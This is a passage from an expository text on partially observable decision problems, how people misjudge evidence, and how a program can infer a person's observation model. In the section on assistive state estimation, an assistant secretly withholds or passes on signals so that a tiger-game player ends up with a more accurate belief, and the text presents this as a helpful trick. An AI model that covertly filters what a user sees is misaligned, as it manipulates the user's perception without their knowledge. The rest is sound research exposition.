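- That belief gives weight only to the models with the smallest KL divergence from the data that this policy produces.

The first condition is the usual one for a rational agent. The second is Berk's result, except that the best-fitting model now depends on what the agent does. The fit is perfect in the example with the two doors, but in general it only has to be the best among the models the agent considers. Esponda and Pouzo's definition also covers several agents who each respond to the others, which is why the equilibrium carries Nash's name. They showed that, under certain conditions, if the behaviour of agents who learn this way settles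 down, it settles at such an equilibrium.

An agent in this position can't rely on more experience of the same kind, because its own policy keeps producing data that support its model. It calculates that the observation that would expose the error has no value, so it would make that observation only for some other reason, for example because it sometimes tries actions at random or because someone tells it to stand at the other door.

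## How people's belief updates depart from the model

An experimenter can detect errors in an agent's observation model that the agent may never notice, because the experimenter sets the true model O. In a typical study, the experimenter explains O to the participants, shows them signals and compares their answers with those that Bayes' rule gives. People usually move their beliefs in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Researchers know a good deal about when people update too much or too little, but much less about why.

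### Misjudged reliability

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, used a task that amounts to a POMDP without actions. A computer drew balls from a mostly red urn and could at some point switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Forty people recruited at the University of Chicago watched series of ten balls and, after each ball, estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The majority colour made up 60%, 75% or 90% of an urn, and the chance of a switch before each ball was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. These numbers stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to estimate O or T. Massey and Wu paid them for accuracy and revealed after each series whether and when the urn had changed.

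System neglect is the hypothesis that people react to the balls and give too little weight to the system that produced them. The raw figures are ambiguous. After a blue ball, in the condition with the most reliable balls and the most frequent switches, the median correct revision was 0.231, and people revised by 0.116. With the least reliable balls and the rarest switches, the figures were 0.056 and 0.022. The shortfall is larger in the first condition, as system neglect predicts, but proportionally larger in the second.

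Massey and Wu also fitted a version of the Bayesian formula in which people can misjudge the evidence by a different amount for each urn. In the 60% urn, a blue ball multiplies the odds of "blue urn" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The fitted model raises this ratio to an estimated power of 1.78, so people acted as if the ratio were 1.5^1.78 = 2.06. That is the correct ratio for an urn with 67% of its balls in the majority colour. The table converts all their estimates this way. The last column comes from another of their experiments, in which 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball instead of stating probabilities.

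| True share of the majority colour | Share people acted on when stating probabilities | Share people acted on when predicting the next ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

In both experiments, people behaved as if the reliability in their assumed observation model Ô was closer to the middle than the true reliability. When predicting the next ball, they acted as if it was about 75%, whatever the urn contained. They treated the transition model the same way. When stating probabilities, they acted as if the four switching chances were about 3%, 6%, 7% and 10% instead of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

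Averaging over the urns would have hidden all this. When Massey and Wu fitted a single power to all three urns in the first experiment, they got 0.99, which looks like almost perfect use of the evidence.

The errors strongly affected when people changed their minds. To predict the next ball as well as possible, a person should start guessing blue once the probability that the urn has switched from red to blue passes 0.5. In the steadiest, noisiest condition, people first guessed blue when the correct probability that the urn had switched was only 0.11 on average. In the least steady, most precise condition, they waited until it was 0.90.

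Random slips could produce part of this pattern. If the correct answer is close to 1, slips will mostly lower a student's answer, which looks like underreaction. To rule this out, Massey and Wu gave 32 other students sequences whose correct final answer was about the same for every urn and switching chance, so that random slips should have the same effect in every condition. Yet 29 of the 32 leaned towards overreaction in noisy, stable conditions and underreaction in precise, unstable ones.

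Later work has found the same tendency elsewhere. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, people forecasting from a time series reacted too strongly to their forecast errors in stable environments and too weakly in unstable ones. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a model of system neglect described the estimates of 30 participants well.

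#### Weak signals and strong ones

Most experiments on belief updating find that people underreact. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that most of these experiments use fairly strong signals. They showed 500 people one card from a deck that was equally likely to be green or purple, and asked for the probability of each color. The card's suit indicated the correct deck with 50.5% to 95.3% reliability.

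People overreacted to weak cards and underreacted to strong ones. If S is the correct change in the log-odds, the average change that people made was close to

0.88 × S^0.76

For a card that is 90% reliable, S is 2.20 and the formula gives 1.60, so people treated the card as if it were 83% reliable. They treated a 75% card as 72% and a 60% card as 61%. A 50.5% card carries almost no information, but they gave it about twice the correct weight. They gave too little weight to cards that were more than 64% reliable and too much to cards that were less reliable than that.

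Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way a card points but have only a rough idea of how strongly. A sensible person would then adjust their estimate towards the usual strength of a signal, which makes weak signals seem stronger than they are and strong ones weaker. A result in an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), fits this explanation. When the decks had identical contents, so that the card pointed neither way, 96% of answers were exactly 50%.

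If people do move their estimates towards a typical strength, they may learn what is typical from the experiment itself. Massey and Wu's participants were about right for the 75% urn, the middle of three. Augenblick and colleagues' participants were about right at 64%, close to the middle of the 16 strengths tested. A reliability of 60% produced a large overreaction in the first study, where it was the lowest value, but hardly any in the second. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks also differ in other ways.

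In the tiger problem, someone who weighed sounds by the formula would treat 85% reliable hearing as if it were 79% reliable. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best plan for 79% hearing is to wait until one side leads by three sounds instead of two. Following that plan when hearing is actually 85% reliable would reduce the total reward from 19.4 to 16.3.

The misjudgement also affects what people will pay for information. In the same earlier version, participants could buy up to three cards before seeing any of them, and they bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones.

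Augenblick and colleagues then checked whether the pattern depends on the abstract setting. They repeated the card experiment with unequal starting odds and found modest neglect of those odds, but the errors in reading the cards remained. They also asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win before and after events such as a made shot. A basket to take the lead changes a team's chance of winning more late in the game than early on. The fans adjusted too little for this difference, so they overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the researchers compared the fans' answers with estimates from game data.

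#### Testing beliefs without knowing the truth

In real markets, researchers know neither O nor everything the traders have seen, but they can still use a property of correct updating. If someone gives an event probability p, their uncertainty about it can be measured as p(1 − p). When they update correctly, the expected squared change in p always equals the expected fall in this uncertainty.

Suppose an agent in the tiger problem hears one sound and correctly assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on that side. A second sound will move this belief to 0.97 or back to 0.50. The average squared change is 0.042, and the agent's uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a belief p, also falls by 0.042 on average. An agent that wrongly thinks its hearing is 95% reliable has a belief of 0.95 after the first sound. The second sound then produces an average squared change of 0.053, but the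 agent's uncertainty rises by 0.018 on average.

Augenblick and colleagues applied this test to prices from about 260,000 sporting events and to options on the S&P 500 share index. In both markets, prices moved too much long before the outcome, when a day's news is weak evidence. This excess disappeared or reversed near the end, with the change coming about two weeks before expiry for the index options. The evidence is useful because the traders had real money at stake, but prices also reflect how much risk traders will accept, and they come from whoever is trading rather than from a typical person.

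A newer model limits how far the pattern should extend. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue that a signal's strength often depends on several features. If people neglect one of them, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If they neglect several, the errors can interact so that people overreact to both, and the paper's experiments support this. To predict someone's errors, a designer therefore has to know which features the person is attending to as well as how strong the signal is.

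### Repeated and missing evidence

A person can judge every source's reliability correctly and still go wrong by treating reports that share a source as independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people do this. Participants had to estimate an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent noisy estimate of it. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could use A's estimate to work out the other three from the averages.

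Suppose A's estimate is 160 and the other three are 80. The best answer is the average of the four, 100. The second group sees 160, 120, 120 and 120. Someone who averages these gets 130, because A's estimate counts for 62.5% of the answer instead of 25%.

Enke and Zimmermann placed each person on a scale called χ, where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average of the messages. The median χ was 0.68 among the 47 people who received overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 in the other group. In the example, a χ of 0.68 gives an estimate of about 120. In a version with higher stakes, in which average earnings nearly doubled, the median was still 0.65.

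In a simpler version of the problem, the median fell to 0.00. Most people can evidently notice that reports overlap and correct for it when the problem is easy enough, which counts against the idea that they have a settled false belief that sources are independent. But individual answers varied even more than in the original version, so a median of zero doesn't mean that everyone got it right.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Benjamin Enke, 2020) studies how people handle missing evidence. Participants estimated an average from a handful of signals, but a computer chose which signals to show them based on whether the signals agreed with their first opinion. Participants knew the rule, so they could have allowed for the signals they didn't receive. Many instead averaged only the signals they saw, which is the same mistake as trusting the companion who reports only sounds from the left.

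Enke's follow-up experiments suggest that many participants never thought of the missing signals. They had the rule for what gets reported, which is part of O, but updated as though the rule did not exist. As with overlapping reports, this mistake was more common in more complicated versions of the task.

### Losing one's place

People in these experiments only state beliefs or make predictions. When they also have to act, they can lose reward by remembering, updating or choosing badly. In *Lost in Virtual Space*, Stankiewicz, Legge and colleagues (2006) separated these causes by comparing people with a POMDP.

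Their participants learned the layout of a virtual building with identical corridors, where many places looked alike, as in the office building of Kaelbling and colleagues. They explored until they could draw its plan correctly twice in a row. The experimenters then placed them at a random spot, facing a random direction, and asked them to reach a target in as few moves as possible. A computer program called the ideal navigator did the same task from the same starting places, with a perfect memory of the layout and an exact belief about its position. A person's efficiency is the number of moves the ideal navigator needs divided by the number the person makes.

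Three people took part in the first experiment, with 320 trials in each of eight buildings. Their efficiency was about 80% in buildings with 10 corridor sections and about 50% in buildings with 80 sections. The ideal navigator also needed more moves in larger buildings, so this decline is beyond what the harder task alone would cause.

Stankiewicz and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time:

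- **Seeing.** If people overlook the far ends of long corridors, hiding those ends from both the person and the program should bring their results closer together. A virtual fog did this for eight people, and their efficiency did not improve.
- **Remembering the layout.** Four people did the task with a plan of the building on the screen. It made no significant difference.
- **Updating the belief.** The screen then also showed every position where the person could be, given everything seen and done so far. Efficiency rose from about 60% to about 95%.

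When people were given the belief, they chose their moves almost as well as the ideal navigator, so their main difficulty was keeping track of the possible positions rather than choosing what to do. The effect was large and appeared in all four people, but the sample was small, and three of the four were volunteers who worked in the laboratory.

The experiment also provides little evidence about misjudged reliability. The corridors contained no noise, so each view ruled some positions in and others out. A person could know O perfectly and still fail because the list of positions was too long to remember. In particle filter terms, the failure may come from having too few particles rather than a wrong Ô.

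Stankiewicz and colleagues also considered whether people were following a simpler rule, in which each view triggers a fixed action. If they were, their moves should be easy to predict from the view alone. Their moves were harder to predict than the ideal navigator's, which seems to exclude this rule. But the test only excludes people who follow the rule strictly, because someone who followed it with frequent slips would also be hard to predict.

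#### A wrong speed or a leaking memory

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues studied a continuous version of the problem in *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias in Visual Path Integration* (2018). People briefly saw a target on a virtual plain and then steered to where they remembered it. They could judge how far they had gone only from optic flow, the apparent motion of the ground past a moving viewer, and they generally went too far.

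Two faults could cause this. People may expect to be moving slowly, and so underestimate their speed and the distance they have covered. Or they may judge their speed correctly but gradually forget some of the distance already covered. In both cases they believe they still have some way to go when they reach the target.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues built a model of each fault, in which the traveller steers to maximise expected reward. The model in which the traveller expects slow speeds fitted people's errors better than the one in which the traveller forgets. It also predicted that the error would reverse on long journeys, because the traveller becomes increasingly unsure of their position. The researchers confirmed this prediction by testing people on longer journeys. The reversal is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit, because they had not chosen the model to produce it.

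This wrong expectation affects every new estimate of speed, so in a POMDP it belongs in the model of how the state changes rather than in the initial belief b₀.

### Belief states in mice

If brains compute something like a belief state, their activity should show signs of it. The best-known evidence comes from dopamine neurons in mice, which fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Researchers can therefore use the response to test what the animal's expectation was based on.

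In *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time* (2017), Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues gave mice an odour followed by a reward after a delay that varied from trial to trial. The reward always came in one version of the task, but in the other it came on only 90% of trials, and the mice had no cue to which trials would be unrewarded.

When the reward always comes, the longer the wait, the more likely it is to arrive in the next moment, so a late reward should be less surprising than an early one. In the 90% version, waiting also makes it more likely that the trial is empty. That probability rises from 0.10 at the start to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45) = 0.18 by the time half of all rewards would have arrived, and to 0.53 when nine-tenths would have, so a late reward should be more surprising than an early one. As predicted, dopamine responses became smaller with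 longer delays when the reward always came and larger in the 90% version, although the odours and rewards were otherwise the same.

Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, trained mice in two situations, one with small rewards and one with large, and occasionally gave them rewards of intermediate size. If a mouse compared each reward with a single average, its dopamine response should rise steadily with reward size. Instead, the response rose, fell and rose again. This makes sense if the mouse first works out which situation it is in. A reward slightly above the small one suggests the small-reward situation, where it is better than expected, while a reward slightly below the large one suggests the large-reward situation, where it is worse than expected.

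Both experiments support the idea that the dopamine system uses an inference about hidden states, but they don't show that a mouse's brain stores probabilities or applies Bayes' rule to them. A mouse might need only a learned summary of recent events, just as the five-state controller is enough for the tiger problem. Waiting for water is also a very different task from weighing reports, as a person does, so these results are weak evidence about how people come to misjudge an observation model.

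### One error, several possible causes

When someone reacts too little to a signal, an observer can't tell from this alone whether an error in Ô is the cause. For example, the driver who estimates a car's distance from a sensor should move her estimate 80% of the way to each reading, because her belief has a variance of 4 and the sensor's noise has a variance of 1. If she moves it only halfway, she may be overestimating the sensor's noise variance as 4, or she may be too sure of what she already believed and treat that belief's variance as 1.

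If the car behind keeps its distance, further readings won't distinguish the two explanations. Both predict that the driver will move a third of the way to the next reading, a quarter of the way to the one after that, and so on, because only the ratio of the two variances matters. If the gap drifts with a variance of 3.2 before the second reading, the predictions differ. A driver who distrusts the sensor will move 57% of the way to that reading. One who was merely too sure of her first belief will move 79% of the way, because the drift has mostly removed the effect of her initial overconfidence.

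People do show this second kind of overconfidence. In a preregistered experiment, Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) manipulated how much people overestimated the accuracy of their own beliefs. People who overestimated it more updated less. The experiment also varied the cost of information, and higher costs made people respond less to signals. Either effect could be mistaken for the effect of assuming an observation model that is too pessimistic.

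Noise in the person's own thinking is another possible cause of these departures. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, had people combine a series of ambiguous images to decide which of several categories had produced them. They separated mistakes in seeing the images, in combining them and in choosing a response. Mistakes in combining the images caused most of the lost accuracy, and about two-thirds of the loss from combining came from variability rather than consistent bias.

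Such variability can be detected by presenting the same evidence twice. Someone who calculates exactly from a wrong Ô will make the same mistake both times, while someone whose calculations are noisy will often give two different answers. A model that allows only for a wrong Ô has to treat the noisy mistakes as systematic, so an assistant using it would correct for errors that might not recur.

The table gives designs that can separate the main explanations.

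| Cause | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong Ô | Let the person compare past signals with the true states | The error shrinks as the person learns how reliable the signals are |
| Wrong or overconfident prior | Vary the starting odds, or let the hidden state change | The error follows the starting odds and fades when the state changes |
| Noisy computation | Repeat exactly the same evidence | The person gives different answers |
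| Too much to keep track of | Show the correct belief, or simplify the problem | Performance improves although O stays the same |
| Simple rule | Change something that matters to Bayes' rule but not to the simple rule | The person's answer stays the same |

No single experiment has used all of these. Repeating the card task with unequal starting odds is an example of the second, and Stankiewicz and colleagues' display of possible positions is an example of the fourth. The mirror experiments come closest to the first, because feedback reduced participants' overestimates. But drivers could improve just as much by learning to subtract a fixed amount from every estimate, without changing how they read the image.

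The causes can also occur together. In the theory of Augenblick and colleagues, people misjudge a signal's strength because their estimate of it is noisy and they reasonably compensate by moving it towards a typical value. The theory therefore predicts a larger error in people who estimate strength less precisely. Consistent with this, the error was larger in people whose answers varied more, in those who felt less certain of their answers and in those who scored lower on a short reasoning test. It also became smaller with practice. A fixed false belief about the cards would not explain these differences so easily.

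### The case against calling people Bayesian

Except for the simple rule, all of the explanations so far assume that people use Bayes' rule but give it the wrong inputs or carry it out imperfectly. Critics object that this makes the theory too easy to defend. Bowers and Davis (2012) argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that researchers can choose priors, observation models and rewards freely enough to fit almost any behaviour after the fact, and that they seldom check whether a non-Bayesian account would fit equally well.

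In the card task, any single answer is correct under some Ô. For example, if someone sees one card and gives a deck a probability of 0.7, that answer is correct under an Ô with a reliability of 70%. A Bayesian model can therefore be tested against behaviour only if a single Ô has to account for several answers.

A wrong observation model can't explain every error people make when updating their beliefs. Massey and Wu recount a finding by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky about a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, where people must judge which side it favours. People find 4 heads in 5 flips more convincing than 32 heads in 60. The second series is stronger evidence, because heads lead by four rather than three and the log-odds are the lead multiplied by the weight of one flip. This holds for any assumed reliability above one half, so misjudging the 70% can't explain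 the mistake. People would make it if they followed a simple rule of looking mainly at the proportion of heads and too little at the number of flips.

This apparent mistake could still be a correct inference from a different model. Suppose people don't believe the 70% and treat the coin's bias as unknown, with every value equally likely at first. Then 4 heads in 5 flips give a probability of 0.89 that the coin favours heads, while 32 in 60 give only 0.70, because a nearly even split suggests a nearly fair coin. This explains the mistake only if people really distrust what the experimenter told them, which a researcher would have to test separately, for example by asking them to bet on the coin's bias.

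Defenders of Bayesian models answer that they never claimed people are perfect. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012), Griffiths, Chater and colleagues argue that Bayes' rule is a language for stating particular hypotheses, and that experiments test those hypotheses rather than the language. On this view, correctly predicting a reversed error on long journeys supports the steering model but does not show that people are Bayesian in general. This seems right, but it also means that a good fit to one task gives little reason to expect the same Ô in the next.

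Massey and Wu's participants could see the contents of the urns on screen and could presumably have repeated the figures, so an "assumed reliability" of 67% for a 60% urn describes how they used the evidence and need not be something they believed. The estimate also varied with how people answered. Those who stated probabilities acted as if that urn were 67% blue, and those who predicted the next ball acted as if it were 77% blue. The two groups were different people, and Massey and Wu warn against comparing the estimates too closely, but a belief about the urn should not depend on the way of answering. They suggest that stating a probability encourages people to adjust their previous answer a little at a time, whereas a prediction has to be one colour or the other.

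## Inferring and correcting a person's observation model

An inferred Ô can be useful even if it only describes how a person uses evidence. A program that can predict how someone will misread a signal can compensate, for example by changing what the person sees. The program can't observe the person's beliefs, so it has to infer Ô from their actions.

### Working backwards from actions

The basic method assumes that the person acts sensibly given their beliefs, and looks for the observation model that best explains their actions:

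1. Choose a candidate Ô.
2. Apply the belief update with this Ô to everything the person has done and observed. This gives a belief b_t for each time t.
3. Work out the probability π(a_t|b_t) that someone with this belief would do what the person actually did. The product of these probabilities over all times is the likelihood of Ô.
4. Repeat this for other candidates and keep the one with the highest likelihood.

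Step 3 has to allow for mistakes, or a single odd action could rule out every candidate. A common choice is the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's expected reward under the person's beliefs and β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. If β is 0, they choose at random.

Suppose a woman playing the tiger game hears the tiger on the left, listens again, hears it on the left again and opens the right-hand door. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that she considers only the immediate reward of each action and that β is 0.2. The table compares three candidates for the reliability she assumes. (These numbers, like the other tiger figures below, follow from the rules of the game and not from an experiment.)

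| Assumed reliability | Chance of listening again after one sound | Chance of opening the right-hand door after two | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.996 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

If she had assumed 65%, two sounds would have seemed far too few, and if she had assumed 95%, she would probably have opened the door after the first. The likelihood is highest for an assumed value of about 82% but nearly as high for 85%, so an observer would need to watch more rounds to estimate it precisely.

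The calculation doesn't use the true reliability of the sounds, so the observer can infer Ô first and compare it with O afterwards. The observer does need to know which sounds she heard, what the outcomes are worth to her, and how she turns beliefs into actions. Published methods differ mainly in which of these they take as known.

### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, did this while taking the transition and observation models as known. One use they suggest is in spoken dialogue systems, where designers can estimate the probabilities by counting but have to adjust the rewards by hand until the system behaves well.

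In one version of the method, the program takes the expert's whole policy as a finite-state controller and compares it with alternatives that depart from it for one step. If the expert is optimal, no alternative can be worth more, so each comparison gives a linear inequality that the unknown rewards must satisfy. The five-state tiger controller has 75 alternatives, counted in the same way as an exact solver's candidate plans.

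More than one set of rewards always satisfies the inequalities. If every reward is zero, for example, every policy is optimal and all the inequalities hold. Choi and Kim therefore design the program to favor rewards that are mostly zero and under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

They also developed three versions that need only a record of the expert's actions and observations, and tested them on 2,000 simulated runs of the tiger game. With their discount factor of 0.75, the expert's policy is worth 1.93. Two of the versions inferred rewards whose optimal policy was also worth 1.93. For the third, the optimal policy was worth 1.79.

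Choi and Kim judged the inferred rewards by the policies they lead to, because rewards that are numerically closer to the true ones can produce a worse policy. Lowering the reward for the correct door from 10 to 5.68 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Giving the agent 3.05 for listening, instead of a penalty of 1, is a slightly smaller change by the usual measure of distance, but it leads to a policy with a value of only 1.02.

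All of this assumes that the expert knows O. If the expert acts on a wrong Ô, the program will mistake the error for an unusual goal. Suppose a player's hearing is 65% reliable, but he assumes 85% and therefore opens a door at a lead of two. If the program uses the correct 65% and keeps the other rewards fixed, this behaviour is optimal only when the penalty for finding the tiger is between 16 and 27, instead of the actual 100. The program will therefore infer that he doesn't much mind finding the tiger, when he is actually too sure that it is behind the other door.

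### Inferring the model and the goal together

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, tried to jointly infer an animal's model of the world and how much it values the reward. They assume that the animal does whatever is best according to its model, which may be flawed, and they call such behaviour rational but not optimal. The experimenter knows the parameters φ that govern the real world and looks for the parameters θ of the animal's model, which include how much it values the reward.

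The experimenter can see where the animal is and what it does, but not what it observes, because the noise arises inside its nervous system. The program therefore starts with a guess for θ, simulates 50 series of observations the animal might have had along its real path, and works out the beliefs they would have led to. It then adjusts θ to make those observations and the animal's real actions more probable, and repeats this with the new θ.

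Each new θ defines a new POMDP, and solving each one from scratch would take too long. So Kwon and colleagues first train a neural network on simulated tasks with many values of θ. The network takes θ as an input, so it can give a good action for any belief under any candidate model.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents, each with a known θ, doing the steering task in which people travel to a remembered target and generally go too far. From 500 trials of about 5 to 15 steps each, the program recovered parameters close to the true ones. The simulated agents came from the same family of models that the program was searching, so this result shows that the search works when its assumptions hold. Real animals may not belong to that family, and Kwon and colleagues present the test as a step to take before studying animals.

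Their set-up also leaves out the error that matters most here, an agent's mistake about how noisy its own senses are. The agent can be wrong about how its controls move it, but the program uses the same θ to generate its private observations and to model how it interprets them. To represent a tiger agent whose hearing is 65% accurate but who believes it is 85% accurate, the program would need separate parameters for O and Ô.

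### How people infer each other's beliefs

People make inferences like these about each other all the time. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tests whether they do so by inverting a POMDP. Its model, called Bayesian theory of mind, treats the observed person as a POMDP agent and uses Bayes' rule to infer the beliefs and desires that would explain that person's path.

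In the main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The campus has two parking spots, and he can see only the nearer one, where the Korean truck is parked. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, turns back and buys Korean food. Onlookers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

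Sixteen people watched 73 animations of this kind and rated the student's desire for each truck and his initial belief about the far spot. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlation for beliefs was only −0.02 for a simpler model in which the student always knew where the trucks were, and 0.10 for a model in which walking took no effort. The latter did poorly because a detour is evidence of a belief only if the student would rather not make it.

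The result for beliefs is weaker evidence for the full model than it looks, because a rule that used only the direction of the student's movement, with weights fitted to people's answers, predicted the belief ratings about as well (0.77). The rule did worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants which food the agent preferred and asked them to infer from its path where three food carts stood. The full model reached 0.91 on this task, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule.

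These correlations measure agreement with onlookers. The student was a triangle on a screen, so he had no real beliefs for the onlookers to be right or wrong about. The test also left out five animations in which the path made no sense for a rational agent, so it doesn't cover people who act badly on their beliefs. In the model, the student sees accurately, so he can have a wrong initial belief b₀ but not a wrong observation model Ô.

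Desires may be easier to infer than beliefs in other settings too. In *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) showed participants someone's emotional reactions to events. Participants could infer what she had wanted in every condition. When she had watched an outcome but not caused it, how well they inferred what she had expected depended on whether they saw her reaction to the expected outcome as well as to the actual one.

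### Why beliefs and goals are hard to separate

The student's path revealed both his belief and his preference because he walked past one truck and later came back to it. A tiger player who always opens a door at a lead of two reveals much less.

Suppose again that the player compares only immediate rewards, and let L be the penalty for finding the tiger. If he believes with probability p that the tiger is behind one door, opening the other is better than listening when 10p − L(1 − p) > −1, or p > (L − 1)/(L + 10). With the usual penalty of 100, the threshold is the familiar 0.90, and a player who assumes his hearing is 85% reliable opens at a lead of two. With a penalty of 30, the threshold falls to 0.725. A player who assumes 65% reliability has a belief of 0.65 at a lead of one and 0.78 at a lead of two, so he also opens at two.

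Many other pairs fit just as well:

| Assumed reliability | Penalties for which the player opens at a lead of two |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 21 to 39 |
| 0.75 | 34 to 100 |
| 0.85 | 63 to 354 |
| 0.95 | 210 to 3,972 |

Watching more rounds won't help if the player always follows the rule, because all of these players behave identically. Occasional slips would reveal a little more, since people slip more often when two actions are close in value, but the observer would also have to know how prone the player is to slips. If the player plans ahead, different penalties fit, as in the example of the player who seemed not to mind the tiger, but more than one pair still fits.

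The difference matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose the player's hearing is really 65% reliable. If he assumes 85% and the penalty for meeting the tiger is 100 for him, he opens doors too soon and needs a correction. If he assumes 65% and the penalty is 30 for him, his belief is already right, and an assistant that made him less confident would only make him listen longer than he wants to.

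Once the observer knows that the penalty is 100, a lead of two implies an assumed reliability between 0.75 and 0.90, which rules out 0.65. A second known penalty, such as 40, would narrow this range. At 40, the player would open a door after a single sound if he assumed a reliability above 0.78, and would wait for another if he assumed less.

### Assistive state estimation

Reddy and colleagues get around the problem by asking people what they were trying to do. Their method, assistive state estimation, then uses the inferred model to decide what to show the person. At each time step, a program called the assistant stands between the world and the user:

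1. The assistant receives the real observation o and updates its own belief b about the state.
2. For each observation õ that it could show, it uses its current model of the user to predict the belief b̂ that the user would form on seeing õ.
3. It shows the õ that makes the KL divergence from b to b̂ smallest, so that the user's belief comes as close as possible to its own.
4. The user sees õ and chooses an action.

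After the task, the user tells the assistant what the goal was. The assistant works out a near-optimal policy for that goal, then looks for the model of the user's belief update under which the user's actions are most likely. It uses the improved model in the next round.

The assistant needs to know the goal only when it is learning about the user. While helping, it tries to give the user an accurate belief and leaves the decision to them, so what it learns from one task can help with another.

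#### A tiger player with an assistant

Suppose a player's hearing is 65% reliable but he assumes it is 85% reliable. The assistant hears the same sounds, knows their true reliability, and can either pass each sound on or withhold it without the player knowing. The table shows what happens if the first five sounds all come from the left.

| Sound | Assistant's belief in "left" | Player's belief if he hears it | Player's belief if he doesn't | Assistant's choice |
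|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Withhold |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Pass on |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.85 | Withhold |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.85 | Withhold |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.85 | Pass on |

The player hears two sounds and opens the right-hand door when the real lead is five. With a discount factor of 0.75, five is the best lead for someone whose hearing is 65% reliable. His observation model Ô is still wrong, but he has used it to reach almost the right belief.

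This is the same trick the companion plays by reporting only sounds from the left, but with a better purpose. It works only as long as the player assumes that the sounds he hears are the only ones.

#### Learning the user's model

The designer's choice of which errors to allow for limits what the assistant can learn. The assistant can learn the observation probabilities in Ô or, if the designer wants to assume as little as possible, the weights of a neural network that turns a series of observations into an estimate of the state. In one simulation by Reddy and colleagues, such a network learned to model a complicated user well enough to improve the assistance, but training took up to 10,000 episodes, far more than a person would sit through.

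The rule that connects beliefs to actions also affects what the assistant can learn. Reddy and colleagues average the near-optimal actions for each known state, so in the tiger problem their model user would listen with the same small probability at every belief. The assistant could then learn nothing from how long a player waits, which is the best clue to his Ô. It could learn only from which door he opens. He opens the door away from most of the sounds, and under this model that choice is most likely if he is certain where the tiger is. The assistant would therefore mistake a cautious player for one who trusts his hearing completely. The problem is less serious in a task such as steering, where people mostly get information without giving anything up.

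Asking about the goal also works better for some goals than for others. A user can easily name the place on a map she was heading for, but would find it harder to put a number on how bad it would have been to arrive late or to find the tiger. The confound remains for anything she leaves out.

### The experiments with people

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people, each of whom did four tasks. For the last three tasks, the table gives an F statistic, which compares the difference between conditions with the variation expected by chance. With 12 people, a value above 4.84 is significant at the 5% level.

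| Task | The user's difficulty | What the assistant does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | Sees the image one row at a time | Chooses the next row | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with random rows |
| Driving | Sees images late | Shows a prediction of the current image | Better driving, F(1,11) = 41.01 |
| Navigation | Has a map without some of the landmarks | Names landmarks on the map | Faster arrival, F(1,11) = 18.02 |
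| Landing | Seems to underestimate tilt | Exaggerates the tilt indicator | Less tilt, F(1,11) = 6.30 |

#### Tasks with a known difficulty

In the first two tasks, the researchers told the assistant what the user's difficulty was. In the digit task, the assistant saw the whole handwritten image and chose which of its 28 rows to reveal next, and the user guessed the digit again after each row. The assistant changed the order of the rows but did not alter what they showed.

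The sentence that gives the two percentages calls the 71.7% user "unassisted", but the analysis behind it compared the assistant with showing rows in random order. Users did much worse with the ordinary display, which revealed rows from top to bottom, than with the assistant, mainly because the top rows of a digit contain little information. So most of the benefit over the ordinary display came from not starting at the top, and the assistant's choice of rows added 2.5 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant (F(1,5452) = 7.97), but the 5,452 degrees of freedom indicate that the test treated successive guesses about the same digit almost as independent evidence, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

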